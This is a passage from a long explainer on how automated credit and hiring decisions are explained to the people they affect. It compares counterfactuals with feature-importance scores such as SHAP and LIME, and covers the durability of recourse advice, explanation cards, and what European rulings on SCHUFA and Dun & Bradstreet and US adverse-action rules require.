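They conclude that an examiner who can run the system should ignore the explanations and test the system directly. That seems right for a regulator, but a refused applicant can't run the bank's model and has only the letter. If the bank is honest, the applicant can take the counterfactual or scores in the letter as true of the model, but cannot conclude that the bank mentioned the most important reason, or the one most open to challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise finds that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contesting decisions. In one of its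 examples, a lender turns down an applicant for living in a neighbourhood with many loan defaults, which a counterfactual about income would not mention.

### How long the advice lasts

People's circumstances and the lender's model may both change while someone is following the advice. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and added artificial trends in people's circumstances, such as fluctuating incomes, to three datasets. They then checked whether the recommended changes still led to a favorable decision at later time steps. On the loan data, a method that treats features as independent succeeded for 92% of people at step 50, 46% at step 60 and 13% at step 100.

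Methods that account for causal effects between features did not solve the problem, and the best reached 39% at step 100. Asking people for larger changes helps only until the trend outgrows the extra margin. A method that forecasts the trend reached 72%, though its results varied widely between runs. On a dataset about income, the simple method fell only from 99% to 88%. The researchers supplied the trends themselves because lenders rarely share records of people who reapply, and the size of the drop depends on the trends they chose.

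How long advice stays valid depends partly on its wording. De Toni and colleagues tested recommendations to change a feature by a set amount, such as earning 10,000 more, from whatever the person's situation had become. A target that fixed every feature, such as an income of 50,000 with a debt of 10,000 and one missed payment, would stay valid as long as the model didn't change.

Acting on recourse can also change the model. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where people share code. Rejected applicants who are advised to be more active could use tools that post trivial updates every day. If many do so, activity stops indicating skill, the retrained model no longer uses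 it, and the company rejects them again. A master's degree teaches people to program, so it will probably still predict skill. König and colleagues therefore want recourse to recommend only changes that make people better qualified. Ordinary counterfactuals do not distinguish these from changes that only improve the model's prediction.

A lender can help protect applicants against new models by recommending changes large enough to satisfy most of the models it might plausibly adopt next. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested three programs that do this, in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. Advice that more often stayed valid after an update also tended to widen the gap between groups in how much applicants had to do. The safest advice steers people towards profiles where successful cases clearly outnumber unsuccessful ones in the data, and those cases mostly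 reflect what the majority does. In hiring, for example, it could favour formal degrees over being self-taught.

Ganesh and colleagues think lenders should share responsibility for keeping past advice valid. A lender usually trains several candidate models of about equal accuracy, and could adopt the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If a random candidate would approve a returning applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k candidates would approve them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.6 and three candidates, that is about 94%. However, the lender has to use one model for everybody, and a candidate that approves one returning applicant may reject another. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 candidates kept more advice valid, but not always all of it. The benefit is also limited to that lender, since no other lender has promised to follow the advice.

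### Explanation cards

If the recipient cannot know which conclusions are safe, the provider can check and say so. Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an explanation card, a short text that states what does and does not follow from an explanation. Their card for a refused loan applicant comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 DM (the former German currency), and adds three things:

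- The advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, whatever happens to the applicant's housing or other loans, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 who also have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

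The applicant can safely save more than the target, but should not assume that the advice will still apply if they change jobs. The condition about the checking account is the most revealing, because someone trying to get their finances in order might well open one, and the plain counterfactual would not have shown that this could lead to a rejection. The applicant can also question that specific condition.

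A second card shows why recipients need to check before going further than the advice. It recommends that a person the model classified as a low earner get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. Working more than 32 hours is safe, but the guarantee no longer holds if the person's education goes beyond a master's.

These ranges are easy to find in a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests to each person's features and gives the same output to everyone who reaches the same endpoint, so the tests that lead to the counterfactual's endpoint define the ranges. A random forest or neural network has no single endpoint that defines them. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual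 exactly in every other feature.

The SHAP card is for a doctor whose model has classified a patient as having heart disease, with a score of 0.565. It shows the patient alongside the 50 most similar patients and lists the ranges they span, such as ages 29 to 62. For each feature, it plots these patients' SHAP values and draws a curve through them. The card's program varies that feature for every patient in the group, reruns the model, and draws dotted lines at the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction.

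If the dotted lines lie close to the curve, the doctor can use the curve to estimate what the model would predict if the patient were older. If the lines are far from the curve, as they are on some of the paper's own cards, the doctor should not infer anything about the effect of age from the SHAP plot. The doctor also should not extend the curve to patients outside the listed ranges.

Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstanding, and they concede that the SHAP card is rather technical. A provider can fill in the text automatically from a template, but each method and use needs its own design. The recipient also has to trust the provider to compute the ranges honestly. The loan card covers only the model that produced it and doesn't show how long the bank will keep that model.

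## Which format does European law require?

European law gives many refused applicants a right to an explanation, but it does not specify whether that explanation should be feature-importance scores, a counterfactual or something else. The EU's highest court suggested in one sentence that a statement much like a counterfactual could be enough. Germany's highest civil court has since held that a credit bureau may have to explain how it weighs different kinds of data against each other, which a counterfactual does not show.

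### The right to an explanation

The right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the European Union since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly serious way. Recital 71, a paragraph in the regulation's preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or on the person's agreement, the person can contest the decision, put forward their own view and demand that a human step in.

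Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. When Article 22 covers a decision, Article 15(1)(h) also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing is likely to mean for them.

Neither article mentions an explanation, but recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no duties of their own, so when Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals in 2017, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a right to an explanation existed.

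Another obstacle was that lenders often buy their scores from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's finances and predicts whether they will pay. In Germany the dominant bureau is SCHUFA. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks referred refused applicants to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA sent them back, saying that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

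The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, closed this gap on 7 December 2023. In *SCHUFA Holding* it held that a credit bureau takes an automated decision by producing a score if another company relies decisively on that score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) reported that this put SCHUFA's business with banks at risk of violating the GDPR. The ruling also meant that the bureau itself could owe applicants an explanation.

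The German appeal court OLG Nürnberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a score is not decisive merely because it might influence a decision. Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that a bureau's legitimate interests cannot authorise an automated decision but may justify profiling that does not lead to one. Profiling is the GDPR's term for using a computer to evaluate personal matters such as someone's finances or reliability.

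### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal apparently treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

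The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain CK's score, and the bureau objected that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK had not received enough information to understand how the score was produced. The bureau told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had complied. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the bureau should disclose.

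That court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that the formula treats alike

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check all this. The SAFE Finance Blog classifies the formula as a global explanation and most of the other items as disclosures about features and their values.

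The expert's list contains neither feature-importance scores nor a counterfactual, but anyone who can use the formula could work out both. For the made-up lender, the list would be its one-line rule and the applicant's three values, while for a neural network it would have to include every weight.

The Viennese court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much. Its questions also contained its own list, which included the influence of each input on the rating. That comes close to asking whether people have a right to feature-importance scores. The CJEU did not directly answer that item but set out what any explanation has to achieve.

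The CJEU began with the phrase "meaningful information". Some language versions of the GDPR use words closer to "useful" or "relevant", and others stress importance or intelligibility. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and understandable. It then considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. In paragraph 57, the court concluded that Article 15(1)(h), read with recital 71, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it reached.

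Under paragraphs 58 to 61, the organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and the complexity of the system is no excuse for failing to explain this. The expert's formula would therefore not have been enough on its own, even though CK could not have received anything more complete.

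### What paragraph 62 allows

The judgment's next sentence is the most favourable to counterfactuals. For profiling like the bureau's, the Viennese court "could, inter alia, find" that telling CK the extent to which different data "would have led to a different result" is sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

A counterfactual fits this description well. It is short, contains no formula, and shows the applicant a change in the data that would have changed the answer. In guidelines that the CJEU cites, the EU's data protection authorities also ask organisations to give "real, tangible examples" when explaining the consequences of their processing, and a counterfactual can serve as one.

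But the paragraph only gives permission, since "could" leaves the choice to the national court and "inter alia" allows other kinds of explanation. The operative part, the formal answer at the end of the judgment, repeats the duty to explain the procedure and principles but does not specify a format.

The paragraph also leaves open whether one counterfactual is enough. A lender can argue that the CJEU is unlikely to have offered an inadequate explanation as an example. A refused applicant can reply that paragraph 61 requires that people understand which of their data the organisation used, and "if your income had been 50,000, you would have received the loan" does not reveal that the lender also used debt and missed payments. The applicant seems to have the better argument. A lender could satisfy both paragraphs by giving one such sentence for each feature, or by adding a list of the data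 it used.

The meaning of "result" matters too. The CJEU's own example of a result is a credit profile, not a refused contract, so an organisation might satisfy paragraph 62 by describing a change in the score:

> With no missed payment, your score would have been 50 instead of 40.

This sentence lies between the two formats. It changes one fact and reports the system's new answer, as a counterfactual does, but it also attaches a number to one feature and doesn't depend on the decision threshold, like a feature-importance score. It may be the only kind of what-if statement a credit bureau can give, because the bureau may not know where each bank sets its threshold. The bank usually doesn't know the bureau's formula either, so neither can work out alone what would have secured the loan.

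SHAP scores are a worse fit for paragraph 62 because a feature's score does not measure the effect of changing that feature. A SHAP explanation would therefore need to include at least its baseline, and probably some what-if examples.

The words "actually applied" could also count against LIME, because its simple substitute model may behave differently from the real one. But the CJEU wasn't discussing explanation software, and a court might well accept a good approximation.

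### Why weights still matter

Paragraph 65 is harder to satisfy with a counterfactual. The bureau must explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the result it had reported to CK and attributed to "equal weighting".

Suppose a bureau scores applicants out of ten on income, debt and payment history, requires an overall score of 5, and tells an applicant that it weights the three equally. The applicant gets 9 for income, 8 for debt and 1 for payment history, which would average 6 and pass. But in the profile that the phone company receives, payment history counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, so the overall score is 1.8 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 4. The bureau could truthfully tell the applicant that a 3 for payment history would have been enough, but that would not explain why the score was 4 instead of 6. To explain that, the bureau would have to disclose that it gave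 payment history more weight.

Ordinary feature-importance scores, such as SHAP's, would not fully explain the discrepancy either. CK's problem was that two rules seemed to give different results for the same person, and SHAP compares two people under one rule. The scores would show that payment history counted heavily against the applicant, but the bureau would still have to say that it had not used the equal weights it described.

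The argument that a full list of feature-importance scores can expose a wrong entry is somewhat weaker here. According to paragraph 63, people can check their data under a separate part of Article 15, which gives them access to it. An applicant who uses that right doesn't need the explanation to reveal the wrong entry, although a letter that mentions a missed payment may prompt them to check.

### The German SCHUFA cases

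Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), considered whether credit bureaus had to disclose weights long before *Dun & Bradstreet*, in a ruling that Blasek (2025) dates to 2014. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, the BGH held that German law at the time required bureaus to tell people which facts about them entered the score, but not the formula for weighing those facts or the make-up of the comparison groups. The reasoning was partly about recourse, since transparency was supposed to help people change their scores. The CJEU instead based the GDPR's right to an explanation mainly on people's ability to contest a decision.

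After the CJEU's judgment, some German courts required more than the CJEU had. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to tell a woman how each item of her data had entered her score and with what weighting (LG Bayreuth, 2025). This order came closer than the CJEU's judgment to requiring a feature-importance score for every feature. In October 2025, the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of only the most influential criteria. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that most German civil courts were nevertheless keeping their old positions and finding new arguments for them.

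Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided four appeals from Dresden on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer 2026) describes the facts of one. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had given companies about him over the previous year. The table showed the probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating of each type of data in plus and minus signs. The probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why it varied.

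Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, lists the types of data:

- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as card applications
- credit use, such as the amount borrowed
- length of credit history
- in some cases, address data

The plus and minus signs gave the man something like a feature-importance explanation without numbers. The BGH held that this would not be enough if SCHUFA's score had decided the outcome. As Pfitzer reports, SCHUFA would then have to explain how it arrived at each rating and how it weighed the types of data against each other. It would also have to explain anything obviously puzzling, such as why the scores differed so widely. Like the CJEU, the BGH did not require the formula or every step of the calculation. A bare list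 of principal reasons, such as American lenders give, would probably not meet this standard.

"Weighting" does not have to mean SHAP scores, however. Under the made-up lender's rule, a missed payment always weighs as much as 10,000 of income, whereas its SHAP score changes with the baseline. The made-up lender could probably satisfy both courts with a short letter:

> Your score was 40. We calculated it from your income, your debt and your missed payments. One missed payment lowers the score as much as 10,000 more debt or 10,000 less income. With no missed payments, your score would have been 50.

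A lender with a more complex rule would find the third sentence harder to write. If it added the 12-point penalty for combining a missed payment with a low income, the weight of a missed payment would depend on the applicant's income. The lender could report the weight for this applicant, an average over all its customers, or the condition itself. Nothing in Pfitzer's account of the ruling suggests that the BGH chose between them.

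SHAP could help explain why one person's scores differ so much. If SCHUFA used the same formula for two enquiries, it could take one as the baseline and divide the difference in score among the data that had changed in between. But it may have used different formulas, since Blasek reports that SCHUFA had six scores for different industries and used more than 250 criteria to calculate them. In that case, it would have to explain the formulas instead.

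### Why SCHUFA won its appeals

The BGH set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that all four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing. The BGH has therefore said that SCHUFA must explain weights if the conditions are met, but it has not yet ordered SCHUFA to give these four people anything.

The BGH held that an applicant has the right to this explanation only if a company based a decision about a contract mainly on the score, whereas the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had actually harmed the claimants. Under the BGH's condition, the right might not cover the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for people's own information and does not pass on to companies.

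The BGH also made the condition easier to prove. Applicants rarely know how a company reached its decision, so they need only show that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that the company took an unfavourable decision around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The BGH expressly rejected the stricter approach of six appeal courts, including the one in Nuremberg. It relied on the principle that rights under EU law must work in practice, a principle Janal had accused the German courts of neglecting.

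Finally, the BGH found two parts of the Dresden order too vague. One referred to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", and the other to the score's "Aussagekraft", roughly how informative it is. "Most strongly" raises a problem familiar from disputes over feature-importance scores, since a list of the top features depends on how one measures influence and where the list stops. The claimants can now reword their requests.

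Hubrig welcomes the easier standard of proof but objects that, on the BGH's reading, people get a detailed explanation only after they have suffered a real setback. Someone who wants to check the weights before applying for a mortgage gets nothing. Getting the explanation afterwards suits a counterfactual, which needs an unwanted result to reverse, but general information about weights would also be useful to people before they apply.

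Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been gradually replacing its old model with a new score based on twelve criteria. Hubrig calls the new score only supposedly transparent, but twelve criteria are far easier to explain than 250. The legal duty may therefore influence which model an organisation uses as well as how it explains that model.

### Trade secrets

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because this format lets organisations keep their models secret. That is less of an advantage after *Dun & Bradstreet*, because a trade secret no longer automatically justifies disclosing less.

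If an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that a country may not settle the matter in advance, which ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The BGH followed this approach when it rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

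Secrecy can still affect the format in a particular case. The CJEU has said that organisations should, wherever possible, communicate personal data in ways that do not infringe other people's rights. A court could prefer a few what-if statements to a table of exact weights if the statements informed the applicant equally well, because they reveal less. But if the applicant needed the weights to contest the decision, the court could order the organisation to disclose some or all of them.

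A court or authority that receives the information can also check whether an explanation is true, which applicants cannot do themselves. A court can, for example, appoint an expert to compare the formula with the letter. CK's case shows the need for such checks, because what the bureau told her seemed to contradict the profile it had given the phone company.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Consumers applying for credit now also have a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, applicable since 20 November 2026. If their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, they can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence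 in Law*, considers Article 18(8) the central provision for explaining credit scores.

This provision is broader than the GDPR in one respect. The GDPR's right applies only when a decision is fully automated or a score determines it in practice. The directive requires only that automated processing be part of the assessment, so it also covers decisions by a loan officer who looks at a score and then makes up their own mind. The lender must explain the decision, and may need the bureau's help to explain a score it has bought.

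The directive's wording doesn't favour either format. "Logic" suggests an account of which features the system uses and how they count, which is easier to give with weights. "Effects on the decision" concerns the outcome, and a counterfactual can show whether a different score would have changed it. Someone refused by a loan officer might need both formats, along with the officer's own reasons.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". As adopted, the Act set August 2026 as its general starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk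 systems.

"Main elements" sounds more like a short list of important features than a counterfactual, because a change that would reverse a decision may involve a minor feature. But the phrase refers to the decision, not only the system's output. If a recruiter rejects a candidate partly because of a computer's ranking and partly because of an interview, an explanation of the ranking would leave out some of the main elements.

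Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 could matter more in recruitment or public benefits, where a human often takes the final decision and the GDPR's right may not apply.

### Explanation or justification?

Górski thinks the choice between formats misses the purpose of the law. In examples from the paper, one applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, and another learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. Both explanations may be accurate and might alert the applicant to possible age discrimination, but neither gives the lender's reasons for treating age this way or shows that the law allows it.

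The argument is based on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it to others. Technical explanations describe how the system reached its answer. Górski wants lenders to give a legal justification as well, and warns that without one the right to an explanation may become a "regulatory fiction" that organisations formally respect but that does little for consumers.

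The purpose of the right supports this view. The CJEU bases the right on people's ability to contest decisions, and applicants can hardly contest a decision without a standard to judge it by. The Consumer Credit Directive supplies part of that standard by requiring lenders to assess consumers using relevant and accurate financial information that is "necessary and proportionate" to the loan. An applicant refused a loan because of their neighbourhood could demand to know how using that feature meets this requirement. A SHAP score would show that the neighbourhood counted against them, but it would not explain how using it meets the requirement.

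However, the courts' wording suggests that an organisation must describe its method accurately rather than justify it, since it must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The BGH was clearer when it considered the score's "Aussagekraft" (informative value). Pfitzer reports that the court held that the GDPR gives people no right to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. If the GDPR does not require a bureau to show that its score predicts anything, it is hard to argue that it requires the bureau to justify every feature.

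Asking for justifications alone is also risky, because a lender might offer a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the system's answer, as a manager might cite a candidate's qualifications after rejecting them for their accent. Górski largely avoids this by asking for a justification as well as the technical explanation, so that the applicant can compare them. A lender that cited the applicant's debts would look bad if its feature-importance scores showed that debt had hardly counted.

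German law may go further than the GDPR. According to Hubrig, a new provision on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. Parliament never passed an earlier government bill on scoring, but Blasek had described its direction as unavoidable. According to Blasek's slides, bureaus should explain, among other things, the weighting of the most influential criteria and how informative the score is. The BGH found almost exactly these two points too vague in the Dresden order.

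## Which format does American law require?

American credit law is more specific than European law about the form of an explanation. A lender that refuses an application must list its principal reasons, which are the features that counted most against the applicant. However, federal guidance lets lenders identify these reasons by comparing the applicant with either of two groups, and the choice of group can change the top reason.

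### The adverse action notice

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress added the duty to the act in 1976. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its section on refusals is *Comment for 1002.9*.

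A lender must send a notice whenever it takes "adverse action", for example by refusing credit, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do so. The notice need not give the reasons, so applicants who don't ask for them may never learn them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender may instead tell applicants that they have a right to the reasons if they ask within 60 days.

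The reasons must be specific. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) cites two statements that Regulation B treats as insufficient: that the lender followed its internal policies, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The made-up lender therefore could not give "you scored 40 and needed 50" as its only reason.

According to the circular, Congress wanted the notices to deter discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain a refusal. It also wanted applicants to know the reasons so that they could improve their credit standing or correct a mistake the lender had relied on. The notices are therefore meant to support both recourse and contesting. Congress also expected them to help competition between lenders.

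### Key factors in a credit score

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision relies on a report from a credit bureau. Anyone who uses a credit score to turn a person down must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The law covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition of key factors, which ranks them by their effect on the score but doesn't specify a baseline for measuring that effect.

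A lender's principal reasons for a decision can differ from the key factors behind the applicant's credit score. Suppose a lender looks at an applicant's credit score and then refuses the loan because the applicant earns too little for the amount requested. The key factors might be late payments and high card balances, but the principal reason would be income. The applicant could receive two accurate lists with no entry in common. The commentary therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA.

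### How much a lender has to tell

Regulation B does not set the number of reasons a lender must give, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". So the applicant is not entitled to know how much a factor counted, what value would have led to approval, or even whether the value was too high or too low.

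Lenders have less freedom over which features they name. The reasons must come from the factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

The reasons must also come from the stage where the application failed. If an applicant passes the computer's scoring and a loan officer then refuses them, the lender has to give the officer's reasons. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

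### Two methods, two top reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score.

The loan example used these two baselines. Its scoring rule is additive, so each shortfall is the SHAP score without its minus sign. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant falls short by 10 points on income, 8 on missed payments and 2 on debt, so income is the top reason. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short by 2 points on income, 10 on missed payments and 1 on debt, so missed payments are the top reason.

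The commentary thus lets the lender use either baseline without telling the applicant which. With only three features, the lender could list them all, and the choice of baseline would change only their order. With thirty features and room for four reasons, the choice could also change which features are listed.

The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to someone who wants a loan. Those people earned only 2,000 more than the refused applicant. A letter that gives income as the first reason, because the average applicant earns 10,000 more, would direct the applicant to a gap that had little to do with narrowly missing approval. The comparison with the average applicant can also be defended, because it explains more broadly why this applicant looks riskier than most.

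Both methods require each factor to have its own score. If the lender deducts another 12 points for the combination of a low income and a missed payment, the commentary gives no rule for dividing those points between the two factors. SHAP provides one, and the commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method it describes. This standard is loose because the two methods can produce different results.

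### Could a counterfactual comply?

A counterfactual is specific, and it can accurately describe a factor that the lender scored. The difficulty is the ban on leaving out a principal reason. The refused applicant's three single-change counterfactuals would fare differently:

- "With no debt, you would have received the loan" names the feature with the smallest shortfall under both methods and omits the other two, so it would probably break the rule.
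- "With an income of 50,000, you would have received the loan" names the top reason under the all-applicants method. But missed payments come close behind, with a shortfall of 8 against 10, and leaving them out would be risky.
- "With no missed payment, you would have received the loan" has the best chance. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant fell 10 points short on missed payments and at most 2 on anything else.

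All three are true, but the lender would have to compute the shortfalls to know which it could safely send, and computing them would already give it the list of principal reasons.

A program that omits features the applicant cannot change would run into the same rule. In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example, a 65-year-old hears only about debt and income although age was the main reason for the refusal. An American lender would have to disclose age if age was a principal reason. (Whether it could lawfully count age in that way is a separate question, since ECOA allows age only in certain scoring systems.)

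Nothing in the commentary prevents a lender from adding a counterfactual to the list, however. It need not explain how a factor counted, but it may. A letter could read:

> Principal reasons: missed payments, income. With no missed payment on your record, we would have approved this application.

The second sentence supplies what the list lacks, and the list limits the lender's freedom to choose a convenient counterfactual.

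### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if it is so complex that they cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. It also said that a lender cannot defend itself by claiming that it does not understand its own method.

In a note to the circular, the CFPB observed that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This would be a problem for LIME and for SHAP scores estimated from samples. A counterfactual is easier to validate because the lender can run the altered application through the model, but this shows only that the counterfactual is true, not that it contains the principal reasons.

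The 2023 circular was about how lenders word their reasons. The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and it objected that some lenders might just tick the nearest one. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. If it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

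Grouping features under a single score, such as one for "payment history" or "purchasing history", handles correlated data well, but the label may be too broad for a lawful notice.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the agency did not consider the withdrawals necessarily final and was still reviewing its guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list still included both circulars in June 2026. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the agency also dropped a 2020 advisory on credit programmes for underserved communities, which it considered outdated after rolling back a fair lending rule.

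The withdrawn circulars were policy statements that imposed no duties of their own. They rested largely on the statute, Regulation B and the commentary, which the withdrawal did not change, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders and applicants have lost the agency's explanation of how those duties apply to such a model, including its note on post-hoc methods and its example about professions. Consumer lawyers may still cite the documents, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on using them in court (NCLC, 2025).

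### Do principal reasons serve the law's aims?

The notice probably deters discrimination more when a feature's name would look bad in a letter than when it sounds respectable. A lender that would have to write "neighbourhood" has a reason to keep neighbourhood out of its model. But in the Federal Reserve study that Braunstein described, the length of a person's credit history served partly as a proxy for age, and a letter could accurately give "length of credit history" as a reason without alarming anyone.

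The format also does little to help applicants detect discrimination after the fact. They see only their own letters, and a list of reasons does not show a refused woman whether the lender would have approved a man with the same record. The law does not require the notice to include the counterfactual that would test this, in which only the applicant's sex changes.

The list does not fully explain what the applicant should change. "Income" implies earning more, but not how much more. "Length of residence" and "age of automobile" may not even reveal the direction, since the lender need not explain how they counted. An applicant might reasonably buy a newer car when the model favoured people who keep their old one. The applicant also cannot tell whether fixing the first reason would be enough or whether all four need attention.

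Principal reasons are better at exposing mistakes, such as somebody else's missed payment on the applicant's record, but this depends on how the lender chooses the reasons and how many it lists. A lender that compared the applicant with all applicants and gave only one reason would mention income and leave the mistake hidden.

### Colorado and California

Federal credit law does not require explanations for most automated decisions about jobs, housing or public benefits unless they involve a credit report. Colorado and California have written broader rules, which will apply from 1 January 2027.

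Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a system's output materially influences a decision, even if a human makes the final choice. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to find out which types of personal data it used, how to correct wrong data and how to ask for a human review.

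The act's disclosure section does not mention principal reasons. The Colorado Department of Law added them in its draft implementing rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August. Under the draft, an organisation has to describe the principal reasons specifically. "Credit score and length of employment" would be enough, but a reference to internal policies would not.

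The August draft goes beyond the federal notice where a system relies on inferences. If an employer's system rejects a candidate because it infers their socioeconomic status from their job history and location, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. If a landlord doubles a deposit because of a risk score, the tenant would learn the score (82 out of 100 in the draft's example) and that it came from their rental history and credit score. However, the tenant would not learn what score would have qualified them for the normal deposit.

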